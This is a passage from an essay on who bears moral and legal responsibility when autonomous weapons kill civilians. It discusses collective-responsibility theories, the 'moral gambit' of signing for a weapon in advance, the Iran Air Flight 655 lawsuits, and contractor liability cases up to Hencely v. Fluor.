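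Conradie points out that punishing individuals also burdens other people. Imprisoning a murderer may leave the murderer's children poor, but few people conclude that murderers should go free. In his main example, crowds shout abuse at members of a military unit whose autonomous missiles have killed civilians, and some of the members' families suffer psychologically from seeing it. He thinks this is not unfair to the families, but that it would be wrong to bully the members' children directly.

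He also limits the blameworthy group to people who take part in the decision procedure that produced the wrong, or who could have used it to prevent the wrong and did not. This excludes the cleaner. A committee member who votes against deploying a weapon but stays on still belongs to the group, unlike one who resigns in protest and does whatever they can to oppose the decision. Someone who stays only because they have children to feed deserves a kinder judgement of their character, but still shares the blame.

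This is more precise than blaming "the company", although it does not protect the cleaner's job. Governments can reduce the damage by choosing the sanction carefully. Ordering the firm to retest every drone in low sun, at its own expense and under outside supervision, would hurt fewer bystanders than banning all its products.

### Excuses, secrets and the victims

Sharing responsibility between an army and its suppliers lets each blame the other. The commander can say that the firm hid the low-sun results, and the firm can say that the ministry asked for an average. If Oimann is right that responsibility is not a fixed sum, neither excuse works logically, because one's guilt does not reduce the other's. But in practice each side holds the evidence against itself, and an investigator who can't get it may blame nobody.

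Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that an audit trail "does not absolve a commander of responsibility" but provides the evidence for holding them to account. The same should apply to a firm's test records. But a contractor that volunteers bad results may lose its next order, and an army can classify the results. Ministries could make disclosure a condition of payment and protect engineers who report problems. This would reduce the incentive to hide bad results but not remove it, because a ministry that chose a drone may not want evidence that it made a poor choice.

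Umbrello's proposed partnership between the military and industry would probably have put the planner in touch with the engineer, but the people who investigate an attack should not be part of that partnership. Engineers and planners can share test results every week and still answer to investigators whom neither group appoints.

The philosopher Peter Asaro, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, says that the American military could sue a supplier over a bad product, but that a victim "wrongly targeted by a system" has "no real legal recourse". Spreading responsibility over the military-industrial complex could make this worse, because the complex has no representative for the victim's relatives to face. A group agent can send someone with the authority to explain, apologise and pay, which is more than an engineer could do alone.

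Payment alone would not settle the matter. Governments could make firms pay without proof of fault, or ask officers to accept the blame in advance, but Oimann distinguishes repairing a harm from finding the right agent to punish for it. She cites John Danaher's argument that people strongly tend to look for someone to punish after a wrong, and that when a robot causes the harm, there may be no appropriate target. Whether the law should satisfy this desire to punish is a separate question, but a relative who wants to know who decided, and why, is asking for something more reasonable than revenge that payment does not provide.

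### Miller: joint responsibility without a group agent

Taylor came to doubt his own approach. In a later paper he examined several philosophical models of collective responsibility and found that they would be of limited use in filling the responsibility gap. Either the models do not apply to the relevant cases, or the responsibility they identify does not remove the problems of having no individual to blame. Several ways of spreading responsibility do not require the complex to be an agent.

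The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) treats collective responsibility as something individuals have together. Roughly, people act jointly if each intentionally does their part and correctly believes that together they will achieve a shared end, which each has because the others have it too. In his example, an analyst watching drone footage of a man digging judges that he is planting a bomb and reports him, and an operator fires. The analyst would not have reported the man without expecting the operator to act, and the operator would not have fired without the report. Both want the man dead if, and only if, he is planting a bomb.

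Each of the two crew members is responsible for their own action and, jointly with the other, for the death. The crew has no further responsibility of its own. Miller still allows for a military unit or institution to be criminally liable as such, but he would count only the members who were jointly to blame as part of it. These might include people who only failed to stop or report others. Commanders would normally receive heavier punishments than subordinates.

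In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* (2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Miller says that "there is not a moral responsibility gap", even if there is a legal one. Politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are responsible for the bad results of deploying it. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

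This reaches the engineer more directly than Taylor's proposal, because the engineer had the information. But it fits Miller's own definition of joint action less well. The analyst and the operator shared an end concerning one man on one day, whereas the engineer wanted the software to recognise lorries and may never have heard of the road the bus was on. One could say that they all shared the more general end of destroying enemy lorries. But that end is broad enough to include the people who refined the fuel, so reasonable limits on responsibility have to come mainly from the knowledge condition.

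This problem doesn't undermine Miller's practical suggestion that institutions can create responsibilities by redesigning people's roles. If the ministry had made the procurement officer responsible for asking how errors varied with light and weather, the officer would probably have asked, and could have been blamed for failing to do so.

### Conradie: the army as the group

Conradie also appeals to group agents, but more sparingly than Taylor does. He agrees that designers, investors, sellers and users as a whole lack the shared decision procedure that an agent needs, although particular firms and committees among them may have one. His main candidate for a responsible group agent is the military organisation that uses the weapon.

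The organisation is responsible if it has what Conradie calls oversight control. A magazine editor has this kind of control over an issue without reading every page, and is responsible for the mistakes they left in as well as the changes they made. An army that sends out a drone, receives its reports and can change its orders has similar control over what the drone does. If a commander releases a weapon with no oversight at all, Conradie can hold the commander responsible without appealing to a group. He compares this to releasing trained war dogs into an area and losing touch with them. Whoever released the dogs is responsible if they attack civilians.

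He even counts the weapon as a member of the group, comparing it to a psychopath who contributes to a team's decisions but cannot appreciate moral reasons. He thinks the weapon itself can never deserve blame, but may have to bear some of the group's burdens, for instance by taking part in its efforts to put things right. This part of the view seems unnecessary, because an army can reprogram a drone without counting it as a member, just as it can repair a lorry.

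The weapons firm and the army therefore answer separately, each for what its own procedures controlled. This divides responsibility clearly, but neither answers for what neither one's procedures controlled. Conradie also assumes, for the sake of argument, that groups can respond to moral reasons and have something equivalent to the attitudes that blame calls for. Someone who rejects those assumptions will prefer Miller's account, which holds individuals responsible.

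### Schulzke and Wood: follow the decisions

Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility. It distributes decisions among people at different levels and limits the autonomy of those below. In his view, the same applies to an autonomous weapon within the chain, so its creators and its civilian and military superiors can be held responsible for what it does, according to the decisions each of them made.

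This suits cases in which it is obvious who made the relevant decision. The law of command responsibility illustrates the difficulty in other cases. Generally, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they had actual control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Oimann notes that commanders train human soldiers, whereas other people largely determine how an autonomous weapon behaves. It is therefore hard to say what a commander should have known about the weapon. Some lawyers also think the doctrine cannot apply, because a machine cannot commit a crime.

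The psychological evidence is mixed. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen put Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers to people in Japan, Germany and the United States. Participants held a commander who sent an autonomous weapon at least as responsible as one who sent a human pilot, and more responsible in Germany and the United States. But Oimann and Salatino (2025), who reviewed this and similar studies, report that participants held that commander less responsible than the human pilot. Some of the blame that would have gone to the pilot did not move to the commander, and participants were quite willing to blame the machine.

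Oimann and Salatino also report experiments on how responsible people feel. Researchers asked participants to estimate the time between an action and its effect, because people perceive that interval as shorter when they feel they caused the effect. In a hierarchy of people, both those who gave orders and those who obeyed showed a weaker sense of having caused the result. Another study found that people who gave orders rated themselves more responsible when a robot carried out the orders than when a person did. Oimann and Salatino acknowledge that commanders who feel less responsible are still just as responsible. But an army cannot count on the chain of command to make its officers careful if giving orders through it weakens their sense of responsibility.

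Wood (2024) thinks philosophers have overcomplicated the question of responsibility. Replying to Taylor's later paper, he argues that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy an autonomous weapon and for everything that follows from it. Filler supports a similar view from the law of war, which requires commanders to foresee a weapon's effects reasonably well. If nobody can reliably understand a system in a given setting, using it there is wrong, and the chain of command that authorises its use is to blame.

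Wood is right that people decide to deploy weapons, and the debate sometimes overlooks this. But "everything following" is too broad. If a supplier had secretly falsified the test results, the commander would still have made the decision to deploy the drone, but the supplier would deserve most of the blame. Filler's condition is also hard to apply to the bus case, because the commander thought the drone's reliability was well understood and had a figure from the ministry to support that belief.

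Developers also make some of the important decisions before deployment, such as setting the threshold for recognising a lorry. Oimann therefore thinks the line between developers and users is blurring, which we would miss by looking only at the officer who sent the drone.

### Who answers for the bus?

Applied to the five people and their organisations, the views give roughly these results:

| | Taylor (2021) | Miller | Conradie | Schulzke | Wood |
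|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Little or no blame | A share, having known about low sun | Blame only if involved in the firm's decision | Answers for technical choices | Not the main concern |
| Product manager | Little, as the firm answers | A share, having known about low sun | Blame as part of the firm | Answers for what the firm disclosed | Not the main concern |
| Procurement officer | Little, as the ministry answers | A share if they should have asked | Blame as part of the ministry | Answers for approving the drone | Answers if this was a decision to deploy |
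| Planner | Little, as the army answers | A share if they should have asked | Blame as part of the army | Answers for the time and place | Answers for a part in the deployment |
| Commander | Some, if the risk was foreseeable | Probably the largest share | Blame as part of the army, and for any fault of their own | Answers for approving the mission | Plainly responsible |
| Organisations | Firm, ministry, army and perhaps the complex | Liable through their culpable members | Firm, ministry and army separately | The chain of command does the work | No group needed |

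None of these divisions is obviously right, but the facts favour some over others. The engineer found the problem and reported it, so could deserve much blame only for failing to pursue it further. The product manager knew the average was misleading, so has a weaker excuse. The commander should probably have asked whether the figure held at dawn. The ministry is more at fault than any individual who followed its contract, because it decided what firms had to report and could have changed the rule at any time. The firm shares the ministry's fault because it understood what the rule concealed.

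Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller would assign less blame. As Oimann explains, they compare weapons to bridges. Society sets a level of reliability, engineers and builders must meet it, and users must respect the limits. If a bridge meets the standard and then collapses in a once-in-a-century storm, nobody may be responsible. The drone also met its standard, but a standard that averages midday and dawn is like one that tests a bridge only for its average load, and whoever wrote it is responsible for that flaw. The bus passengers also never agreed to any level of risk, unlike a public that votes for the government that builds its bridges.

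Some uses of autonomous weapons will still cause deaths that no reasonable standard would have prevented. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, would stop looking for a morally guilty party and assign responsibilities according to what is effective and fair. This could give the firm a duty to investigate and the state a duty to compensate. It seems sensible as policy, and it would help the relatives of the dead more than debating whether groups have minds. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted someone to be responsible for the killing itself, not just for dealing with it afterwards.

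Responsibility for the missing connection between the firm and the army also does not require the complex to be an agent. In an example by the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson, three men on a beach see ten children drowning, and each man can swim out and save one child. If they push a heavy raft into the water together, they can save all ten, and it seems that together they ought to. They are not an organisation and have no decision procedure, but each can call to the others and start pushing. The firm and the ministry are in a similar position. Only the firm can supply error rates for low sun, rain and darkness, and only the ministry can make sure that planners see them before choosing when to attack. If one proposes this and the other refuses, the one that refused will clearly be to blame if another bus is hit.

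## Signing for a weapon in advance: responsibility by acceptance

The five people in the bus case learned only after the attack that anyone might hold them responsible for it. In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo, who studies the ethics of defence technology at Oxford, and Alexander Blanchard proposed that an army be allowed to use an autonomous weapon only if someone had accepted responsibility in advance for whatever it might do, including things nobody could foresee.

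### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard agree with Matthias that machines that adapt can undermine the usual conditions for blame. They doubt that the chain of command solves the problem, partly because reports lose detail as they move up. The most senior officers, who are supposed to carry the most responsibility, may know the least about how a weapon behaves in a particular place. They think blaming a general simply for holding the post would be "nominal" and might make the general a scapegoat.

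They want "meaningful" moral responsibility instead, which has three requirements. The responsibility must rest on the person's own intentions and decisions. The person must have had enough information to consider the alternatives. The person must also accept any blame or praise as a judgement of their own character rather than of their office.

Nobody can foresee everything an adaptive weapon will do, so the people who design, develop and deploy it can meet these requirements only by taking what Taddeo and Blanchard call a moral gambit. They go ahead knowing that the weapon may surprise them, hope that it does no unintended harm, and accept responsibility if it does. This acceptance must be voluntary, so they cannot be bound to it by an order or a job description, and an operator with no say in whether to use the weapon does not take the gambit.

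To support people facing this choice, defence institutions should follow eight recommendations:

1. Buy systems whose reasoning people can follow directly, because an explanation added to a black box may misrepresent it.
2. Assess with the makers how predictably the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, and improve it where it is unpredictable.
3. Make sure that those who decide on its use understand both the weapon and the place where it will operate.
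4. Show them how the makers developed it and how the ministry bought it.
5. Justify each use as necessary, after weighing its risks and benefits.
6. Minimise the risk of killing anyone, for example with a remote off switch.
7. Set up a process for finding mistakes, assessing the harm and making amends.
8. Audit the weapon and the way the institution buys and uses it.

These are good rules even for someone who rejects the gambit. In the bus case, the third and fourth rules would probably have brought the low-sun results to the commander's attention. But following the rules can't reveal a danger that nobody has discovered, and the gambit is meant to deal with such dangers.

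### Why only non-lethal weapons

Taddeo and Blanchard reject the gambit for weapons meant to kill people, because the person who signs would be gambling with other people's lives. The duty to distinguish civilians from military targets rules out gambling with civilian lives. The argument about soldiers is harder. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that even if soldiers give up their right not to be killed, they do so expecting the enemy to kill them intentionally and under shared rules, not because a machine did something unintended. They conclude that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. Taddeo (2024) returns to the gambit in a separate chapter of *Ethics of artificial intelligence in defense*.

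This excludes many of the weapons that started the debate, but the boundary is unclear. Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons by their purpose, so one built to destroy equipment counts as non-lethal even if it sometimes kills. An army could argue that the Harpy is non-lethal because it attacks radars, although people may be working beside them. Taddeo and Blanchard answer that the risk of unintended deaths must be as low as possible, but they leave the acceptable level to later research. That level matters because the signature would count most when a "non-lethal" weapon kills someone.

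### Chomanski's bind

In *A Moral Bind?*, Chomanski (2023) considers what would happen to someone who lost the gambit. In his example, Jay, a senior military official, signs for a non-lethal weapon that unpredictably does serious damage. Chomanski argues that if Jay is morally responsible, he should normally face some legal, professional or reputational consequence. Without one, Jay may still feel responsible and outsiders may blame him, but his institution has not held him accountable.

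Chomanski expects very little would happen to Jay. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake, but the defence secretary accepted two senior commanders' advice to punish nobody. According to an Amnesty International report that Chomanski cites, American military justice relies heavily on soldiers' own accounts, and a commander decides whether a case goes to trial. Outside pressure is also weak, since voters and politicians know little about military matters and only ten reporters covered the Pentagon full-time in 2010. In such an institution, officers could sign readily because they would face no penalty, and they would probably use the weapons too often.

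Suppose instead that the army does hold people to their signatures. Kay could probably save innocent lives by using an autonomous weapon, but its ethics audit is not quite finished. If she uses it and something goes wrong, her superiors will blame her for haste. If she waits, nobody will blame her for deaths the weapon might have prevented, so she waits.

Chomanski's main evidence for this comes from medicine. In the early 1980s, reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration were ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. Their supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. As a military parallel, Chomanski cites two lawyers who wrote, twenty years after the Srebrenica massacre, that UN peacekeepers still "fear penalties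 for action rather than for inaction".

A lenient army therefore makes the signature meaningless, and a strict one discourages people from using weapons when they should. The two halves of the argument are in tension, since officers have little reason to fear blame if armies rarely punish anyone. Chomanski notices this and suggests that peacekeepers may differ because they answer to both the UN and their own governments. He doesn't want to abandon the gambit, and asks which kind of mistake an army should try harder to avoid.

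For weapons, too much caution seems the smaller danger. An army that leaves an autonomous weapon unused usually has other weapons, whereas a patient may have no substitute for a new drug. Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, make a similar reply in defence of their 2015 "blank check" proposal, which inspired part of the debate. They suggest that less autonomous machines might provide most or all of the benefits. That would not help Kay if she had no such machine.

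Fear of personal liability may already be slowing the adoption of AI by armed forces. In the Oxford Internet Institute podcast *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?* (2025), Taddeo named it as one reason for the slow pace, and said she would worry more if they adopted AI too quickly. The other guest, the retired general Sir Chris Deverell, complained that people discuss the risks of acting far more than the risks of not acting.

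### Is anyone free to refuse?

Chomanski's evidence concerns what institutions do after someone signs, but institutions can also influence the decision to sign. When a superior asks a soldier to volunteer, the request can be hard to tell from an order. Champagne and Tonkens call such people "voluntold" and think that blaming them for what a robot does later amounts to framing them. They make an exception for a job with well-defined duties, because whoever takes the job accepts those duties. Taddeo and Blanchard do not think that accepting a role is enough to make someone responsible for unforeseen outcomes. Their stricter rule seems right, because an officer who took a post before a weapon existed could not have judged that weapon at the time.

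An engineer can refuse to sign without disobeying a military order, but may lose a promotion or a job. The firm could also keep asking until somebody agreed, and the signature would then come from whoever worried least about the weapon. Acceptance is therefore voluntary only if refusing carries no penalty, and it protects other people only if a refusal delays the weapon until someone has dealt with the objections.

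Even a commander who signs freely cannot know all the risks. Champagne and Tonkens distinguish not knowing whether a familiar kind of harm will occur from not knowing what kinds of harm are possible. A commander can estimate how often a drone will mistake a tractor for a tank, but not the likelihood of a danger nobody has thought of. Champagne and Tonkens hold that signing means accepting such unforeseen dangers too.

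Britain has something close to a sign-off. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe a toolkit that uses an ethical risk's impact and likelihood to determine who must "own" it, with more senior approval for higher risks. Each of the ministry's component organisations has also nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These arrangements make it easier to find someone who should have asked questions. But the duties come with a post, so by Taddeo and Blanchard's standard the responsibility would be nominal unless the officer had also chosen to accept it personally.

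### Does a signature make blame fair?

In 2022 the philosopher Maximilian Kiener raised a more basic objection to the blank check, which also applies to the gambit. Blaming someone implies that they did something wrong without a good excuse. If the person who signed was careless, others may blame them even without the signature. If they took proper care and had good reason to use the weapon, they did nothing wrong, and signing a form cannot change that. Kiener compares blaming them because they signed to hating someone merely because they declared themselves worthy of hatred.

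Champagne and Tonkens reply that the signature is an indirect kind of fault. The robot could not have acted unless someone vouched for it, and that person knew it might do harm. But taking a known risk isn't always wrong; surgeons, for example, do it whenever they operate. The law does sometimes punish people who are not at fault, but Kiener points out that it mostly does so for minor offences that, unlike killing innocent people, carry little stigma.

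Kiener thinks a signature can still make someone answerable, meaning they owe the victims an explanation and perhaps an apology, help and steps to prevent a recurrence. A promise works in a similar way, by giving another person a claim they did not have before. People involved in developing or using the system could even accept this duty after the harm. Champagne and Tonkens object that accepting it so late deters nobody and that perhaps nobody will volunteer. Kiener replies that institutions could make answerability a condition of certain jobs, and that this is fairer than requiring people to accept blame because it demands much less of them.

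The most convincing account is that a signature creates a duty to answer, but only what someone did can make them guilty. In a later article, Kiener (2025) argues that the problem with AI is an abundance of responsibility rather than a "responsibility gap". If he is right, many engineers and officers may owe victims an answer even if they signed nothing.

### Smith: responsibility as a fair share

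Smith, who has taught military ethics to American officers and midshipmen, holds that a person is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does when an institution fairly assigns them that responsibility. They need not have volunteered for it. He models this on John Rawls's theory of justice, in which institutions, rather than individual citizens, work out how income should be distributed, and citizens have a duty to support institutions that do so fairly.

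One reason is that individuals cannot carry the burden alone. If a drone clearing a building classifies someone inside as a combatant in a split second, its commander has no time to check. Another is that designers and the people who write military doctrine shape what soldiers can see and do, so judging only the soldier ignores much of what produced the decision. Smith adds that some values, such as legitimate authority and assured protection for civilians, depend on institutions as well as virtuous individuals.

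Smith uses Rawls's veil of ignorance to assign responsibility fairly, imagining that people choose the rules without knowing which position they will hold. Someone who might turn out to be a young lieutenant would insist that contractors, officials and politicians also face consequences. Someone who might be one of those contractors would not excuse the lieutenant completely. The consequences can also differ between parties. A firm might have to compensate the victims, a commander might lose the chance of promotion, and someone else might face criminal liability.

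Smith has seen computer simulations that defence consultants use to test tactics and that indirectly influence what the armed forces buy. The simulations contained no civilians. The consultants' connection to any later death is too remote for ordinary blame, yet they had far more time to think about civilians than a lieutenant in combat will have. His approach can assign them a duty that we would miss by searching for a guilty individual.

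Smith considers only positions inside the defence system. People who know they will never be civilians under attack may agree on rules that suit insiders. Adding civilians to the possible positions would fix this and would probably lead people to choose guaranteed compensation and independent investigators. But it would not answer Chomanski, whose evidence suggests that armies may not enforce even fair rules.

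### Two signatures for one drone

In a hypothetical case, a drone finds enemy radio jammers by their signals and burns out their electronics with a microwave pulse. The contractor's chief engineer signs for the design, and a brigade commander signs for its use in a particular district. Both have studied the test results and could have refused to sign. A damaged generator at a clinic then gives off radio noise that closely resembles a jammer's signal. The drone disables the clinic's equipment, and two patients on ventilators die. No reasonable test would have revealed the problem.

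Taddeo and Blanchard would hold both the engineer and the commander morally responsible, because both took the gambit. Since the drone was not meant to kill, they were allowed to take the gambit as long as the risk of deaths was as low as possible. If the drone had been meant to kill the jammers' crews, neither should have signed.

Champagne and Tonkens would hold the commander mainly responsible, assuming the commander decided to switch the drone on. They treat whoever activates a robot as vouching for it, which avoids the problem of many hands but leaves the contractor with little responsibility. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, would also hold the commander responsible, whether or not the commander had signed for the drone.

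On Kiener's view, neither the engineer nor the commander deserves blame, but both owe the families an answer. The engineer can explain why the drone mistook the noise for a jammer, and the commander can explain why it was flying near a clinic.

Chomanski would ask how their employers respond. If neither faces consequences, the signatures were a formality. If both lose their careers, the next commander may refuse to sign even when a jammer is stopping ambulances from calling for help.

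In Smith's view, the two signatures would not settle the matter. Fair rules might require the firm to compensate the families, the army to review the commander's decision, and the ministry to add damaged generators to its tests.

Kiener's and Smith's answers work well together here. The families would have two named people who must explain what happened, and compensation would not depend on proving that either was at fault. If it later emerged that the engineer and the commander had ignored other units' reports of false signals from damaged generators, both would deserve blame whether or not they had signed.

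## Iran Air Flight 655 and the makers of Aegis: the contractor in court

Families who want a contractor to explain a death usually have to sue. A judge can then order the firm to hand over its test records, whether or not anyone signed for the weapon. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was using Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles so that a crew can track many targets at once. Some of the victims' families sued the United States and the companies that built Aegis. The courts dismissed their claims without deciding whether Aegis was badly designed.

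### The shootdown and the inquiry

Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport that the military also used. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes how Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators reconstructed the events from the ship's recordings.

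| Time (GMT) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:47 | The airliner takes off, and Aegis detects it 47 nautical miles away |
| 6:49 | The ship begins radio warnings, which get no reply |
| 6:50 | A console briefly shows a signal that the crew associates with Iranian F-14s |
| 6:51 | The captain tells headquarters he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 6:52 | The aircraft comes within 20 miles, but the captain holds his fire |
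| 6:53 | The ships send their last warning; soon afterwards a crew member reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 6:54:05 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 6:54:43 | Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship |

The airliner never sent the F-14 signal. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had set the equipment to listen near the airport and the equipment did not follow the airliner automatically. The airliner was climbing the whole time, but a crew member reported that it was descending. Medical experts suggested that he was under so much stress that his mind rejected data that did not fit the attack he expected.

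Captain Will Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision. He relied on his air-defence officer, who repeated a report that the aircraft was descending. The officer had not checked the readout on his own console, which showed the aircraft climbing. The large screens in front of them could not show altitude in real time.

A system can work as its designers intended and still be badly designed for the people who use it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and collected accurate data, and that identifying an aircraft still required human judgement. But he also recommended redesigning the displays so that a captain could pick out the crucial information, and looking for a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

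How much this mattered depends on how much the false report influenced the captain. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that the report alone settled the matter. If Crist was right, a single number on the large screen might have saved the airliner. Crist also found a planning fault in the standing instructions, which required ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and he said he would have them corrected.

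The recordings also showed errors in the Pentagon's account. Crowe had first announced that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that early leaks from the inquiry blamed the crew, not Aegis. Crowe finally concluded that nobody on the ship was culpable and that Iran bore the principal responsibility, because it had started the gunboat fight and let an airliner fly into it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no one in the Navy would face discipline. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that the defence secretary had one administrative censure withdrawn.

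### The families' claims

Relatives of four passengers sued the United States and twelve defence contractors in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. The judge dismissed the case, *Nejad v. United States* (1989), partly because the Secretary of the Navy had invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows the American government to withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The judge accepted that any trial would reveal how Aegis worked.

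Another group of relatives sued the United States and the manufacturers of Aegis, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided their case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). They alleged that the United States had operated the Vincennes negligently, that the manufacturers had designed Aegis defectively, and that both failures had contributed to the crew's mistake.

The judges held that courts can sometimes review military action. In 1900 the Supreme Court had ordered the return of two Spanish fishing boats that the US Navy had seized in wartime. But people can sue the United States only where it has consented, and Congress has excluded claims arising from combat "during time of war". The judges held that this exclusion covered the undeclared fighting in the Gulf and would have applied even if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

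They gave three reasons for the exclusion. The threat of being sued makes people more careful, but Congress did not want soldiers to hesitate in battle. War also produces countless innocent victims, so it would be odd to compensate only those harmed by negligence. Finally, few Americans would want to punish their own troops for harming people while defending themselves.

These reasons are much weaker for manufacturers. Engineers design a display over months or years, not under fire, and a navy should want extra caution at that stage. Only the point about singling out some of war's victims applies equally to manufacturers.

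The manufacturers could not claim the government's immunity, but the Ninth Circuit protected them for another reason. It held that in wartime "no duty of reasonable care" is owed to people against whom authorised military force is directed. Aegis was meant partly to protect American sailors, but not their enemies or people associated with them. The judges reasoned that if the Navy owed the passengers no such duty, a lawsuit should not impose one on its suppliers.

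The ruling concerned negligence claims for damages. It did not give anyone general permission to be careless with civilians in war, and the laws of war require attackers to do what they can to check that a target is military, and to spare civilians. Still, the ruling leaves civilians like the passengers, who had done nothing except board a scheduled flight, in an odd position, because the Navy's mistake in treating the airliner as an enemy aircraft helped to defeat the claim that the mistake was negligent.

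Courts have also dismissed American claimants' suits because of military secrecy. The widow of Nathan White, the Navy pilot killed by a Patriot missile in 2003, sued Raytheon. In *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts accepted that she could make an initial case from public information. But Raytheon wanted to argue that the Army had known the Patriot's limits and used it anyway, and it could not prove this without military secrets. The judge dismissed the case because Raytheon could not have had a fair trial, and the family never learned whether evidence for its defence existed. In the earlier *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation*, an appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over a frigate's missile defences because secrecy left the claimant without enough evidence to make an initial case.

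### The government contractor defence

A contractor has a separate defence when it builds what the government ordered. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash into the sea off Virginia in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. The escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. His father sued the manufacturer, and a jury awarded him $725,000. An appeals court overturned the award. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), decided six days before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, a majority agreed that military contractors needed protection, though it sent the case back for clarification. A contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if:

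1. the government approved a reasonably precise design for it,
2. the contractor built it to that design, and
3. the contractor told officials about any dangers that it knew of and they did not.

The majority reasoned that choosing a military design involves weighing safety against fighting power, and that the government should make that choice. If juries could hold contractors liable for the result, firms would refuse the work or raise their prices, which the public would pay. The warning requirement stops firms from hiding dangers to protect a contract.

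The defence has limits. If the government buys an air-conditioning unit and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature, because adding it would not have broken the contract. The defence would also not normally protect a contractor if an official had ordered standard helicopters by model number.

In the invented bus case, the firm would have trouble with this defence. The ministry asked for an average error rate of no more than 1 per cent but did not specify how the drone should recognise lorries, which makes the contract look more like the one for the air conditioner. The firm also knew about the errors in low sun and did not report them. The same fault could lead to different results in court depending on whom the drone killed. If it had hit its own side's soldiers instead of a bus, their families might have got past the contractor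 defence. The bus passengers' families would also have had to overcome the Ninth Circuit's ruling about people under attack.

The warning requirement also covers only dangers the supplier *knows* about, so a firm that never tests its drone at dawn need not warn of faults that appear only then. Justice William Brennan objected in his dissent that a contractor could use the defence however obvious the defect was, "so long as the contractor missed it", and that government approval might be no more than a rubber stamp. This is a serious weakness for weapons that learn, because careful testing may be the only way to find their most important faults. The defence can protect negligent programmers as well as the non-negligent ones Sparrow excused.

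### *Hencely v. Fluor*

Lower courts later gave contractors in war zones wider protection, until the Supreme Court cut it back in April 2026. The case concerned the supervision of a worker on a base rather than a weapon. Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, was supposed to supervise an Afghan employee who turned out to be working for the Taliban. He took tools his job did not require, built a bomb and walked around unescorted for nearly an hour. The explosion killed five people and wounded seventeen, including Winston Hencely, a young soldier who had confronted him. The Army found that Fluor's poor supervision was the main contributing factor.

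An appeals court had dismissed Hencely's suit because Fluor was working under military command in a combat setting. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The majority held that a combat setting does not protect a contractor from being sued over conduct the government neither ordered nor authorised. Federal policy can block such a lawsuit, if at all, only where the conduct can fairly be treated as the military's own.

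Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent that trials like this would put military decisions before juries. For example, Fluor would probably argue that the Army should never have let the bomber onto the base. According to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), contractors are likely to reconsider their risks and prices because claimants can now look for differences between what the government wanted and what the company did.

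The change is less certain for weapon makers. The majority did not mention the Flight 655 case, and a contract to supply a weapon is different from one to run a base. Still, the Ninth Circuit had protected the makers of Aegis without asking whether the Navy had chosen the displays that misled the crew, and it now seems that a court should ask. The older contractor defence might apply if the Navy approved the displays, but if the company chose them, it would be harder to attribute the choice to the military.

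Even so, the families of civilians under attack would have to persuade a court that the manufacturer owed them a duty of care, and the government could still invoke the state secrets privilege. The new ruling most helps soldiers injured by a contractor that broke its instructions.

### Can a developer commit a war crime?

Criminal law offers another route, since prosecutors can act without a claim from the victims. In 2014 the lawyers Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack examined whether developers of autonomous weapons could be liable for war crimes. They took the possibility seriously because autonomy transfers some of a soldier's decisions to the people who build the weapon. But a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, and developers have often finished their work before the conflict starts. This is less of an obstacle to prosecuting engineers who update a drone's software during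 a war, as many now do.

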